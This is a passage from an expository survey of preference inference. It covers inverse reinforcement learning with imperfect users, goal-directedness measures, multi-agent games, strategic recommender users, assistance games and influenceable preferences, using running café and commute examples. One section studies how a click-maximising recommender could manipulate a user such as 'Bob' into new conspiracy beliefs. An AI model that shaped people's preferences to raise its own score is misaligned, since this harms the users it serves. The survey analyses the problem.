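A weaker assumption limits how much the user loses by choosing badly, without specifying how the user chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function under which each observed person falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount. Suppose the values of the two lunches are positive and sum to 1, and the worker, who eats at the near café 80% of the time, loses at most 0.1 per lunch on average. If the near café is better, the average loss is 0.2 times the gap between the two values, so the gap can be at most 0.5. If the far café is better, the average loss is 0.8 times the gap, so the gap can be at most 0.125.

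A colleague who has the same tastes, always eats at the far café and loses at most 0.3 by doing so would reduce the first limit to 0.3. Each new person can only shrink the set, and if the people vary enough, the set can approach the right one even if nobody chooses perfectly. Here the set still includes both preferences, as well as complete indifference, under which no choice is a mistake. The declared limits are also normative assumptions, and a limit that is too strict will exclude the truth.

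### Why better predictions are not the answer

Christiano's objection explains why the method that predicted best could do so badly. A perfectly accurate model of the worker would reproduce the eight near lunches and the two far ones, and an assistant that followed it would book the far café two days in ten. To do better, the assistant has to know which lunches were mistakes. Machine learning normally judges models by their predictive accuracy, which gives no guidance on this. Christiano therefore calls the model of the user's errors "the main affair", because it specifies which parts of the user's behaviour the assistant should keep and which it should discard.

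He doubts that describing people's errors will be any easier than describing their behaviour completely, because decisions come from many interacting processes rather than from a rational agent with some noise added. A principled answer to what the brain optimises might well be reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by "what a person wants". Cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but he thinks it will more likely show that the question wasn't well defined.

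This argument suggests that a good error model is hard to find, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people are nearly rational. He expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company. Choosing between two cafés is presumably one of the easy cases, as are most of the tasks researchers have used to test their methods on people.

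### Choices in settings nobody has observed

No real observer knows an agent's complete policy. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far behaviour in one environment determines behaviour in another. They write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that chooses what is best according to its own causal model of the world. In their main results, the observer knows the agent's objective, sees the consequences of each decision, and can assume that the agent's beliefs about those consequences are correct. The only unknown is how the agent thinks the consequences come about.

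Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, which lead to good outcomes for 40% and 60% of patients. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. Now suppose the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Two causal models, both consistent with everything the observer has seen, imply opposite choices:

| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B | Best treatment |
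|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

A worker who avoids the far café on rainy days may dislike walking in the rain, or may expect the café to be crowded with people taking shelter. A covered walkway would bring the worker back in the first case but not in the second.

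Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision after a change of this kind. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

The same approach shows the limits of what behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs. In the medical example, the system's behaviour is consistent with believing that anywhere from 0 to 40% of the patients who receive B do badly but would have done well on A. So the observer can put bounds on how much harm the system thinks it causes. But its behaviour reveals nothing about whether it believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient's prospects would be the same if they had belonged to a different group.

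The bounds are wider for agents that resemble real users. In the original example, B's advantage over A after the change could be as low as −0.4. If the agent's beliefs about the old environment may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, this lower bound falls to about −0.55. If the agent also overlooks small differences in value, the observer can rule out an option only when another is certain to be better by more than the agent would overlook. And if the agent pursues an objective with no known relation to the one the observer has measured, its past behaviour places no limit on what it will choose in the new setting.

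## Deciding whether a user has an objective at all

Every method so far returns an objective for any record of behaviour, even if it comes from something that wants nothing. From a thermostat's record, inverse reinforcement learning could return a preference for 20°C. If the office worker chose each day's café by flipping a coin, one café would get at least eight of the ten lunches about 11% of the time. In those cases, the Boltzmann rule with beta at 1 would put the gap between the cafés at 1.39 or more, although the worker had no preference. A modeller therefore needs a way to judge whether the user has an objective before relying on an estimate of it.

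### Two views of what an objective is

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how it is built. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his position as the view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

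*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the neural network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. "It wants to win" is a shorter description of the network than a mechanical one, which is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

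We have to weigh prediction against simplicity because otherwise almost anything can pass for an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) quotes a definition under which a system is an "as-if agent" if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that some theory of rationality recommends. But *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* points out that for many systems we can work backwards to a utility function and beliefs that fit. Calling a system an expected utility maximiser therefore predicts little unless we also limit how complicated the utility function and beliefs may be.

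On the opposing view, an objective has to correspond to something inside the agent. *Levels of Agency Demo* (2024) shows three simulated creatures that look for food, and argues that systems can act identically and still differ in agency. Suppose one worker plans a route to the far café every day, and another has memorised the right turns for every possible set of roadworks. They would make the same trips, but only the first would be working out a route. A research project funded by the Templeton Foundation formalises this view with an "interpretation map" from a system's internal state to its beliefs and goals.

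If two workers would behave identically in every situation, no prediction could favour one description over the other. But a real observer sees only a few situations, and knowing what goes on inside the worker would help to predict behaviour in the rest. Someone has to justify the interpretation map, though, and with people an observer usually has only behaviour to go on. The measures below all start from behaviour, so they are closer to Dennett's view.

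### Counting the policies that do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposes to judge a candidate objective by how hard it is to do as well on it by accident. Her definition, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, draws policies at random from a prior and asks what share of them do at least as well as the user's actual policy. The smaller the share, the more goal-directed the user is towards that objective. The score is the negative logarithm of the share:

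g(U) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(a random policy does at least as well on U as the user)

*Project Proposal Testing the IBP Definition of Agent*, whose writers warn that they may have misunderstood some of Kosoy's ideas, gives the corresponding probability of each objective:

P(U) ∝ 2<sup>−K(U)</sup> × 2<sup>g(U)</sup> = 2<sup>−K(U)</sup> / (share of policies that do at least as well)

K(U) is the objective's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. An objective with a long description is therefore justified only if it makes the user's behaviour look less accidental.

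For the ten lunches, let a policy be a sequence of ten choices, and give all 1,024 sequences the same prior probability. The worker visited the near café eight times. Of the 1,024 sequences, 45 have exactly eight near lunches, 10 have nine and one has ten, so 56 do at least as well as the worker's choices if the objective is to maximize visits to the near café.

| Candidate objective | Sequences that do at least as well | Factor in its favour |
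|---|---|---|
| Visits to the near café | 56 | 18 |
| Visits to the far café | 1,013 | 1.01 |
| Following exactly this sequence | 1 | 1,024 |
| Avoiding exactly this sequence | 1,024 | 1 |
| Nothing matters | 1,024 | 1 |

The objective that rewards exactly this sequence has by far the largest factor because it overfits, copying the record exactly. But its description has to specify ten choices between two cafés. If that makes the description 10 bits longer than "visits to the near café", the objective's probability falls by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which more than cancels its advantage. The simpler objective is then about 18 times as probable.

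The same table shows that ten lunches are weak evidence that the worker wants anything. A factor of 18 is about 4.2 bits, so "nothing matters" is the more probable explanation if "visits to the near café" takes more than 4.2 bits longer to describe. A record of 100 lunches with 80 at the near café would be much stronger evidence, about 31 bits, because only about one sequence in 1.8 billion has at least that many visits there.

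Kosoy thinks that this kind of measure answers Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that behaviour and simplicity can't reveal preferences. It does deal with their degenerate pairs, but partly by assuming, in effect, that people do better than chance at getting what they want. A user who deliberately minimises their objective gets no credit, because every policy does at least as well as theirs. This normative assumption is reasonable, but the lunches don't establish it.

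### Which policies to compare with

The cancellation works for any number of options N. With four cafés, each further day that the copying objective specifies makes the share of matching sequences four times smaller, which is a gain of a factor of four. It also adds one symbol to the objective's description. A symbol that picks out one of N options takes about log<sub>2</sub> N bits, so here it takes two, and the penalty is also a factor of four. If a symbol took only one bit, the copying objective would gain a factor of two every day and eventually beat everything else.

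The cancellation fails when the record has a pattern. Suppose the two far lunches fell on Fridays, and describing "near, except on Fridays" takes five bits more than describing "visits to the near café". After ten days, the timetable objective has a factor of 1,024, which is divided by a penalty of 32, so it is already favoured by 32 to 18. If the worker keeps to the timetable for another ten days, the ratio rises to about 190 to 1. People's behaviour is full of such patterns, so with a uniform prior over policies, a long enough record will tend to favour an objective that merely describes what they do.

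*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests a simplicity prior over policies, which gives higher probability to policies with shorter descriptions. If the timetable takes n bits to describe, a random draw from this prior produces the timetable policy with probability about 2<sup>−n</sup>. However long the record is, it can then favour the timetable objective by a factor of at most about 2<sup>n</sup>. That objective also takes about n bits to describe, so its length penalty cancels the whole gain.

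This prior also lowers the factor for ordinary preferences. "Always go to the near café" is a very simple policy, and it makes more near visits than the worker did. If it has a prior probability of 10%, at least 10% of draws do as well as the worker, so the factor can't exceed 10. The 100 lunches that gave a factor of 1.8 billion under the uniform prior would give at most 10. This change makes some sense, since someone who goes to the same café every day may just be following a rule. But the measure can then miss a real preference whenever the best way to satisfy it is simple.

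Behaviour scores higher when it is hard to match without pursuing the objective. Suppose the roadworks move every day and the worker always finds the quickest way to the far café. No short list of turns would do as well, and the objective is still easy to describe. The net score is still limited, because a route-planning program that aims for the far café is itself a policy. Its description is about as long as those of the planner and the objective together, so the net score can't be much more than the length of the planner's description.

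### What the measure cannot do

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A modeller can find a short description of an objective but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. Estimating the share of policies that do as well is also hard. For the 100 lunches, a modeller sampling random sequences would need billions of draws to find one that matched the worker. Any practical version would have to approximate both quantities, and the approximations could bias its results.

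The choice of programming language matters too, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity results. A change of language that shifts the description lengths by a few bits hardly affects a score of 1,000 bits, but it could easily overturn the 4.2 bits from the ten lunches. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy says there is no canonical way to attribute a utility function to a rock, and hopes for a stable answer only when a policy is highly goal-directed. She also conjectures that two utility functions behind the same ideally rational policy must be nearly equivalent. According to a later note on the page, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

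That agenda introduces a newer measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It looks for an uncontrived utility function and prior beliefs under which the policy does well, so the observer doesn't need to know what the user believes. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. She says she doesn't yet know much about its other properties.

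A more basic objection is that the measure finds the objective a person's behaviour serves, which they may not endorse. For example, the smoker who wants to quit might smoke on all ten days of a record. With the uniform prior, only one sequence in 1,024 does as well on "days with a cigarette", while every sequence does at least as well on "days without one". If the two descriptions are equally long, the first objective is 1,024 times as probable as the second. Favouring simpler objectives can make the problem worse. If a person's behaviour serves "feeling happy" and "a life I would approve of after reflection" equally well, but the second takes 20 bits longer to describe, the first is about a million times as probable.

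Choosing the simplest objective may leave out a user's occasional slips, because including them would make the objective longer. It is less likely to leave out a habit like smoking every day, which is very easy to describe.

Kosoy rejects the general complaint that humans are too irrational to have utility functions. She argues that asking what an AI system ought to do for us assumes that we have values. She compares the idea of a human utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astrophysics although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people turn out to consist of several agents, or to have preferences that change over time, she would extend the theory as needed. Her argument is a good reason to try modelling people as agents, but it doesn't show that the objective with the highest score is the one that matters to them.

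### Finding the user as well as the objective

Kosoy intended the measure for a larger plan called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI system from existing, such as the person who switched it on. She has since renamed the plan Physicalist Superimitation, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the current version as informal. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI system would:

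1. Work out which programs are running and use ADAM to decide which of them are agents. This is also meant to settle where the user physically ends.
2. Pick out the user by cause and effect. Someone who sits in front of the system when it starts up, for example, affects it and responds to it much more directly than anyone else.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's objective from the program they were running before the system began to influence them.

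The system would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses.

The aim is to pursue the user's goals much better than the user can, but Kosoy notes that the inference is presumably exact only for a perfectly goal-directed user, whose performance nobody could improve on. For a less capable user, errors in the inferred objective might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She proposes giving the system an advantage that doesn't depend on the user's mistakes, such as more information or faster computation. For example, an assistant with live traffic data could get the worker to lunch sooner even if the worker already made perfect use of what they knew. Whether such an advantage is enough is an open problem.

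### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to choose between Dennett's two stances. A "device" responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, with some randomness, and an "agent" pursues a goal but takes a wrong action with some probability. They give each type a prior probability of one half, average over all the rules and all the goals, and calculate how probable each type is given the behaviour.

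The experimenters tested this on a triangle that they could steer along any path around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, and an agent's goal was always one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the scores they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
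| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Followed the walls | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | Agent | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In the third row, a clumsy route still counted as goal-directed, which is encouraging for anyone who models imperfect users. The fifth row's result depends on allowing agents to change goals. If the agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

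The result for following walls also depends on the list of goals, which didn't include "stay close to a wall", so the method couldn't attribute that goal to the triangle. In the random case, a model that gave each direction a probability of one quarter would have been about 20 times better than the device description, but the method had to choose between an agent and a device. These are demonstrations on a few paths, and Orseau and colleagues say that comparing the results with human judgements would be informative.

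The method can't tell whether the café worker has an objective if every lunchtime presents the same situation. A device that goes to the near café with a fixed but unknown probability, all values being equally likely, produces the ten lunches with probability 1/495. So does an agent that wants the near café and errs at a fixed but unknown rate. The two are the same model, so the odds stay even however many lunches are recorded.

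### Comparing an objective with chance

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an objective predicts someone's actions than random guessing does. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of success that the user could have on an objective, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level. It then selects whichever of these policies best predicts the user's actions:

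MEG = highest average of [ln P(action) − ln(1 / number of actions)], summed over decisions

In their example, a piece of cheese is on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's choice has an average log probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

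The worker also chooses the near café 80% of the time, so each lunch scores 0.19. Ten lunches score 1.93 in total, so the best-fitting Boltzmann rule makes the record about 7 (e<sup>1.93</sup>) times as probable as a fair coin would. Unlike the gap in the Boltzmann rule, the score doesn't change if the modeller doubles the objective or adds a constant to it.

MEG is zero for anything the user can't influence, so the worker can't count as pursuing sunny weather. But someone who does as badly as possible on an objective scores the same as someone who does as well as possible, so the lunches also score 0.19 for "visits to the far café". MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving worse-than-random behaviour a negative score, which would make the score for the far café −0.19.

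If the objective is unknown, the modeller supplies a class of candidates and MEG uses the one that best predicts the user's behaviour. Adding candidates can never lower the score, and there is no penalty for a contrived objective. If the class includes "follow the timetable", a worker who follows a timetable gets the maximum score. A reliable thermostat also gets the maximum for keeping the room at the right temperature. A high MEG score therefore shows that behaviour depends systematically on an objective, and a modeller who wants to exclude thermostats has to add another requirement.

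MacDermott and colleagues proved these properties and demonstrated their algorithms in small-scale experiments. In one experiment, they varied the task's difficulty while the simulated agent always acted optimally. This tests the calculation, but it doesn't show how well MEG would work on a person whose objective nobody knows.

The three measures compare the worker with different alternatives, which is why they disagree about the same lunches:

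| Measure | What it compares the objective with | Result for the ten lunches | Protection against contrived objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's measure, uniform prior | Other policies | 18 to 1 for "near" | A penalty for length |
| Agents and devices | Fixed reactions | Even odds | A chosen list of goals |
| MEG | Random choice | 7 to 1 for either café | A chosen class of objectives |

Predicting choices better than a coin flip is easy, so a modeller who wants to attribute an objective to someone should at least compare it with a simple habit too. The ten lunches can't distinguish an objective from a habit, but a change in the surroundings could help. If the office moves across the road, a worker who has only learned to turn left at the door will end up somewhere else, while one who wants the near café's food will find a new way there.

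## When other users and the system itself respond

A user's environment includes other people with their own objectives. Suppose Nina can drive to work by two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes if she has it to herself and 20 if another driver is using it, while route B always takes 15. She takes B whenever Tom is on A.

An observer who ignores Tom sees Nina spend 15 minutes on a trip that could take 10, and may infer that something about B, such as the scenery, is worth at least 5 minutes to her. An observer who counts Tom as part of her environment sees that A would have taken 20 minutes, so B saves her 5. This observer can infer only that she wouldn't spend more than 5 extra minutes to avoid B.

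### When other people can count as fixed surroundings

The observer can build Tom's behaviour into the transition probabilities and use the methods for a single user if his behaviour is stable and the model includes what Nina knows about it. Tom may still vary his route from day to day, as long as the probability of each route doesn't change in response to what Nina does.

Nina's knowledge matters because she may have to choose a route before she can see the road. Suppose Tom takes A on 80% of days, at random. Route A then takes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 minutes on average, so she should take B every day. A is empty on one day in five, and she then loses 5 minutes by taking B, which looks like a mistake to an observer with a traffic log. If she had heard on the radio that A was empty and still took B, her choice would be evidence that she likes B.

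Treating other people's behaviour as fixed works best in a large crowd. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) uses mean-field games, in which each person's reward depends on how the whole population behaves, but no one person can change the population's behaviour. One commuter among 100,000 has almost no effect on traffic, so an observer can hold the traffic fixed while inferring what that commuter wants. The observer can't hold it fixed when predicting what happens if the city closes a bridge, because many commuters will change route at once.

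### When users anticipate one another

Now suppose that Nina and Tom choose at the same time, and each knows that the other is also trying to avoid traffic. Nina's travel times are as follows, and Tom's are the same with the names swapped:

| | Tom takes A | Tom takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Nina takes A | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Nina takes B | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Each driver's best route depends on what the other does, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own policy. This game has three equilibria: Tom always takes A and Nina always takes B, Tom always takes B and Nina always takes A, or each takes A with probability one half. In the third, A takes 15 minutes on average, the same as B. Researchers in inverse game theory look for objectives that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium.

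Suppose the observer sees Tom take A and Nina take B every day. Fitting each driver separately would suggest that they have opposite tastes, although both may only want to get to work quickly. The equilibrium reading allows for that, but if we express how each driver feels about B as a number of minutes, we can conclude only that this number is at least 10 for Tom and at most 20 for Nina. When Tom moves away, Nina will switch to A if her number is 15 but stay on B if it is 5.

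*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a single observed equilibrium fits too many reward functions, including some that would significantly change the game's equilibria. Even an observer who knew both objectives would have to predict which equilibrium the drivers would reach.

When both drivers randomise, one driver's choices can reflect the other's tastes. If Nina finds B as bad as an 18-minute drive, she will randomise only if A also takes 18 minutes on average, which requires Tom to take A 80% of the time. An observer who applied the Boltzmann rule to Tom's record alone would conclude that Tom likes A.

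Drivers can also coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each person, and nobody gains by ignoring it. For every recommended action and every alternative to it,

Σ P(recommended action, others' actions) × [utility of the recommended action − utility of the alternative] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over what the others might do. If a coin toss sends one driver to A and the other to B, the driver on A takes 10 minutes instead of 15, and the driver on B takes 15 instead of 20. Each averages 12.5 minutes, compared with 15 when they randomise separately. In both cases Nina takes A half the time, so her record alone suggests that she is indifferent. To tell the cases apart, the observer needs both records. Drivers who randomise separately meet on A on a quarter of days, while those who follow the coin never do.

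Real drivers may not be in any equilibrium. If Nina and Tom each respond to where the other was the day before, and both start on A, they will both switch to B the next day, back to A the day after, and so on indefinitely. *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (2022) notes that such fluctuations can persist, and looks for the parameters that best explain the observed play.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, also relax the requirement. They define regret as how much a person could gain by changing only their own action, and assume that people prefer situations with less regret, but not that people have none. For every possible weighting of features such as travel time and distance, a prediction must involve no more regret than the observed behaviour. They choose the qualifying prediction with the highest entropy. Because the prediction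 must meet this condition for every weighting, the method seems better suited to forecasting traffic than to inferring what a particular driver wants.

Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) found in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* that the choice of behavioural model can matter a great deal. In their traffic simulations, two drivers approach a junction without signals and each decides whether to wait or go. One method assumes a correlated equilibrium, while the other assumes that each driver responds to the other driver's last action by the Boltzmann rule. If both drivers keep following this rule, the frequencies of their joint actions settle into a single long-run pattern whatever actions they start with, so the observer doesn't have to choose between equilibria.

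When the simulated drivers followed a correlated equilibrium, the equilibrium method estimated their objectives with an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.043 for the Boltzmann method. The equilibrium method predicted 86.4% of actions when a signal directed the drivers. When nothing coordinated them, it fitted poorly, and the Boltzmann method predicted 72.6% of actions. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the equilibrium method in the uncoordinated case, so the size of the difference there is unclear. Each method did best on data that suited its assumptions, but an observer of real drivers wouldn't know in advance which assumptions to make.

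A user's errors can sometimes help a system infer what they want. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) considers games in which one side moves first, such as a shop that sets prices before customers decide what to buy. A customer who always chooses perfectly will never buy a product that is worse than another at every price the shop tries, so the shop can't find out how much worse it is. A customer who makes occasional errors will sometimes buy it, and how often they do is evidence of how much they value it, provided the shop knows how errors depend on value.

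An observer can also intervene. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) presents an algorithm for learning people's utility functions by paying them and sending them signals, without assuming that they are in equilibrium. Suppose Tom stays on A and the observer offers Nina a growing payment to join him there. If B feels to her like any other 15-minute drive, she will switch once the payment is worth more than 5 minutes to her. If B feels like a 5-minute drive, the payment must be worth more than 15 minutes. The test fails if Tom hears about the offer and moves to B.

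### Users who know that a system is reading their choices

The system observing users is also part of their environment, and they may respond to it. Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers have to consider how people will interpret a system as well as how it will interpret them. For example, someone who knows that a music service learns from their clicks may click to influence what it plays next.

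Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, distinguish naive users from strategic ones. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way is best at the time. A strategic user considers how the response will affect later recommendations. In a version with T recommendations, they choose the policy that maximises

expected Σ<sub>t=1</sub><sup>T</sup> U(recommendation<sub>t</sub>, response<sub>t</sub>)

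where the user's beliefs about the algorithm determine how they expect later recommendations to depend on earlier responses. Two people with the same tastes can therefore respond differently to the same song because they have different ideas of how the system works.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random whatever people did, so differences between the groups had to come from what the researchers told each group.

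The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also gave each participant one of three instructions at random. In the first, they said that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and in the second, to how long people listened to each song. The third included no information about the algorithm.

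Participants who heard that ratings mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The first group gave 2.9 more ratings than people who had no information, and the second gave 3.0 fewer. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls.

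Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because people who heard about listening time gave fewer ratings although their instructions didn't mention ratings, and people who expected recommendations made more clicks that nobody had mentioned. These are good points, but one result fits less well with the idea that people were steering the algorithm. The information about the algorithm didn't have a significantly larger effect on people who expected recommendations, although only they had anything to gain by steering it. Cen and colleagues call this surprising, but suggest elsewhere that people may steer algorithms out of habit, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

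In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants said they behaved this way on real platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the free-text answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree. The individual answers are more informative. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't play too many similar ones. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research in which users also ignored content they liked.

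A system that took the thumbs-up at face value would be wrong about the song but might still recommend music the participant wanted. In the theoretical model, strategic behaviour can likewise help the platform when the algorithm stays fixed and the platform's interests are close enough to the user's. Problems arise when the platform uses the data to design a different algorithm, because users will then respond differently. If the platform switches to a signal that users don't yet know about, such as scrolling speed, they may learn to manipulate that as well.

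Cen and colleagues recommend algorithms that give users no reason to be strategic and guarantee them a minimum average payoff. They also suggest letting users choose between several algorithms and give feedback. A platform could also tell users clearly what it tracks, as the researchers did in the experiment. Users might still try to steer it, but the modeller would better understand what they believed they were doing.

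Users also try to influence what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to do this. Some do so to promote creators they think the algorithm suppresses. This works because recommenders use one person's ratings to predict another's tastes, and may miss a small group's preferences if they have too little data about that group.

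Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They added interactions with ten less popular books and their authors to the records of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books. Recommendations improved for the readers who wanted the less popular books, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But an observer who treated the added interactions as a record of personal taste would be wrong about every user who took part.

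### Assistance games

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the user acts as if nobody were watching. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the user knows that the system is learning. Researchers now often call such models assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's objective. Only the person knows the objective at the start, and both know that the robot has to learn it. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes this as a zero-sum game, which seems to be a mistake, since neither player can gain at the other's expense.

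Suppose an assistant watches where the office worker has lunch today and then books the next four lunches at the same café. The worker normally values the far café at 6 and the near one at 5, but today's rain lowers the far café's value to 4. A worker who ignores the assistant goes to the near café and gets 5 × 5 = 25 over the five days. A worker who knows that the assistant is learning walks through the rain to the far café and gets 4 + 4 × 6 = 28.

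Let g be how much more the worker normally likes the far café, and suppose the assistant knows that rain reduces that café's value by 2. If the worker were ignoring the assistant, that walk would make sense only if g were more than 2. If the worker is teaching, it makes sense whenever (g − 2) + 4g is positive, so g need only be more than 0.4. The true value of g is 1, so an assistant that doesn't realise the worker is teaching will overestimate how much they like the far café.

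The assistant can also make the opposite error. If it expects to be taught but the worker isn't thinking about it at all, it will draw too weak a conclusion from the walk. Assistance games deal with this by assuming that each player understands how the other will act, but users of real recommenders often have to guess. These games also have the usual problem of several equilibria, because a signal can mean whatever both players expect it to mean, and they still require the person to know what they want.

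### Systems that change what people want

A system's actions may also change the objective it is trying to infer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to allow for this. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>. The system's action a affects both the next state of the world and the next θ:

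P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Suppose the worker would give the near café 5 and the far café 6 today, but after ten lunches at the near café would give them 8 and 4. An assistant has to book 100 lunches, all at the same café:

| Whose scores count | Near café every day | Far café every day |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's on the first day | 500 | 600 |
| The worker's after ten near lunches | 800 | 400 |
| The worker's at the time of each lunch | 770 | 600 |

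The assistant should book the far café if judged by the scores the worker started with, but the near one if judged by either of the other two standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Watching the worker for longer would not resolve the ambiguity. After ten lunches at the near café, a worker with a beta of 1 would choose it 98% of the time. An observer who saw only those choices would conclude that the assistant had been right all along, even though its bookings had produced the preference.

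Many existing systems use one of these standards implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time in effect use the person's scores at each moment. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would make him a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, ten exposures are worth 800 in total, so by this standard the system should convert him, although he would object at the start.

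Using the initial scores would protect Bob but can cause the opposite problem. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the patient would later have questioned.

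The model doesn't determine which self should count, because the same numbers in the table can describe different cases. The worker may have come to love the near café because they learned to enjoy spicy food, or because the assistant hid every mention of the alternative. Most people would probably respect the new preference in the first case but not in the second. Including θ in the state of the world doesn't help, since someone must still decide which reward function to use.

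Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a system whose user can change. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many settings. The researchers suspect that no definitive standard exists, but note that people help one another acceptably without one.

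## Checking the model and acting on what it infers

A model can predict a user's choices well and still return the wrong objective. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of a shop whose customers like cold drinks on warm days, but whose sales records don't include the temperature. The records also don't show how much anyone likes a drink, so the modeller has to infer it, and most methods of fitting the model only find the values that best predict sales.

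Suppose a customer prefers a cold drink to a hot one by 2 on warm days and a hot one by 2 on cold days, with beta at 1. They buy the cold drink on 88% of warm days and 12% of cold days. If half the days are warm, a model without temperature will estimate the gap at 0 and correctly predict that half the purchases are cold drinks. But the customer is never indifferent, and the model will still predict 50% in a heatwave, when the right figure is 88%.

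The modeller may also attribute the effect of the weather to something that varies with it. If the shop discounts cold drinks every summer, the model will overestimate how much customers care about price, and a discount in January will sell fewer drinks than the model predicts.

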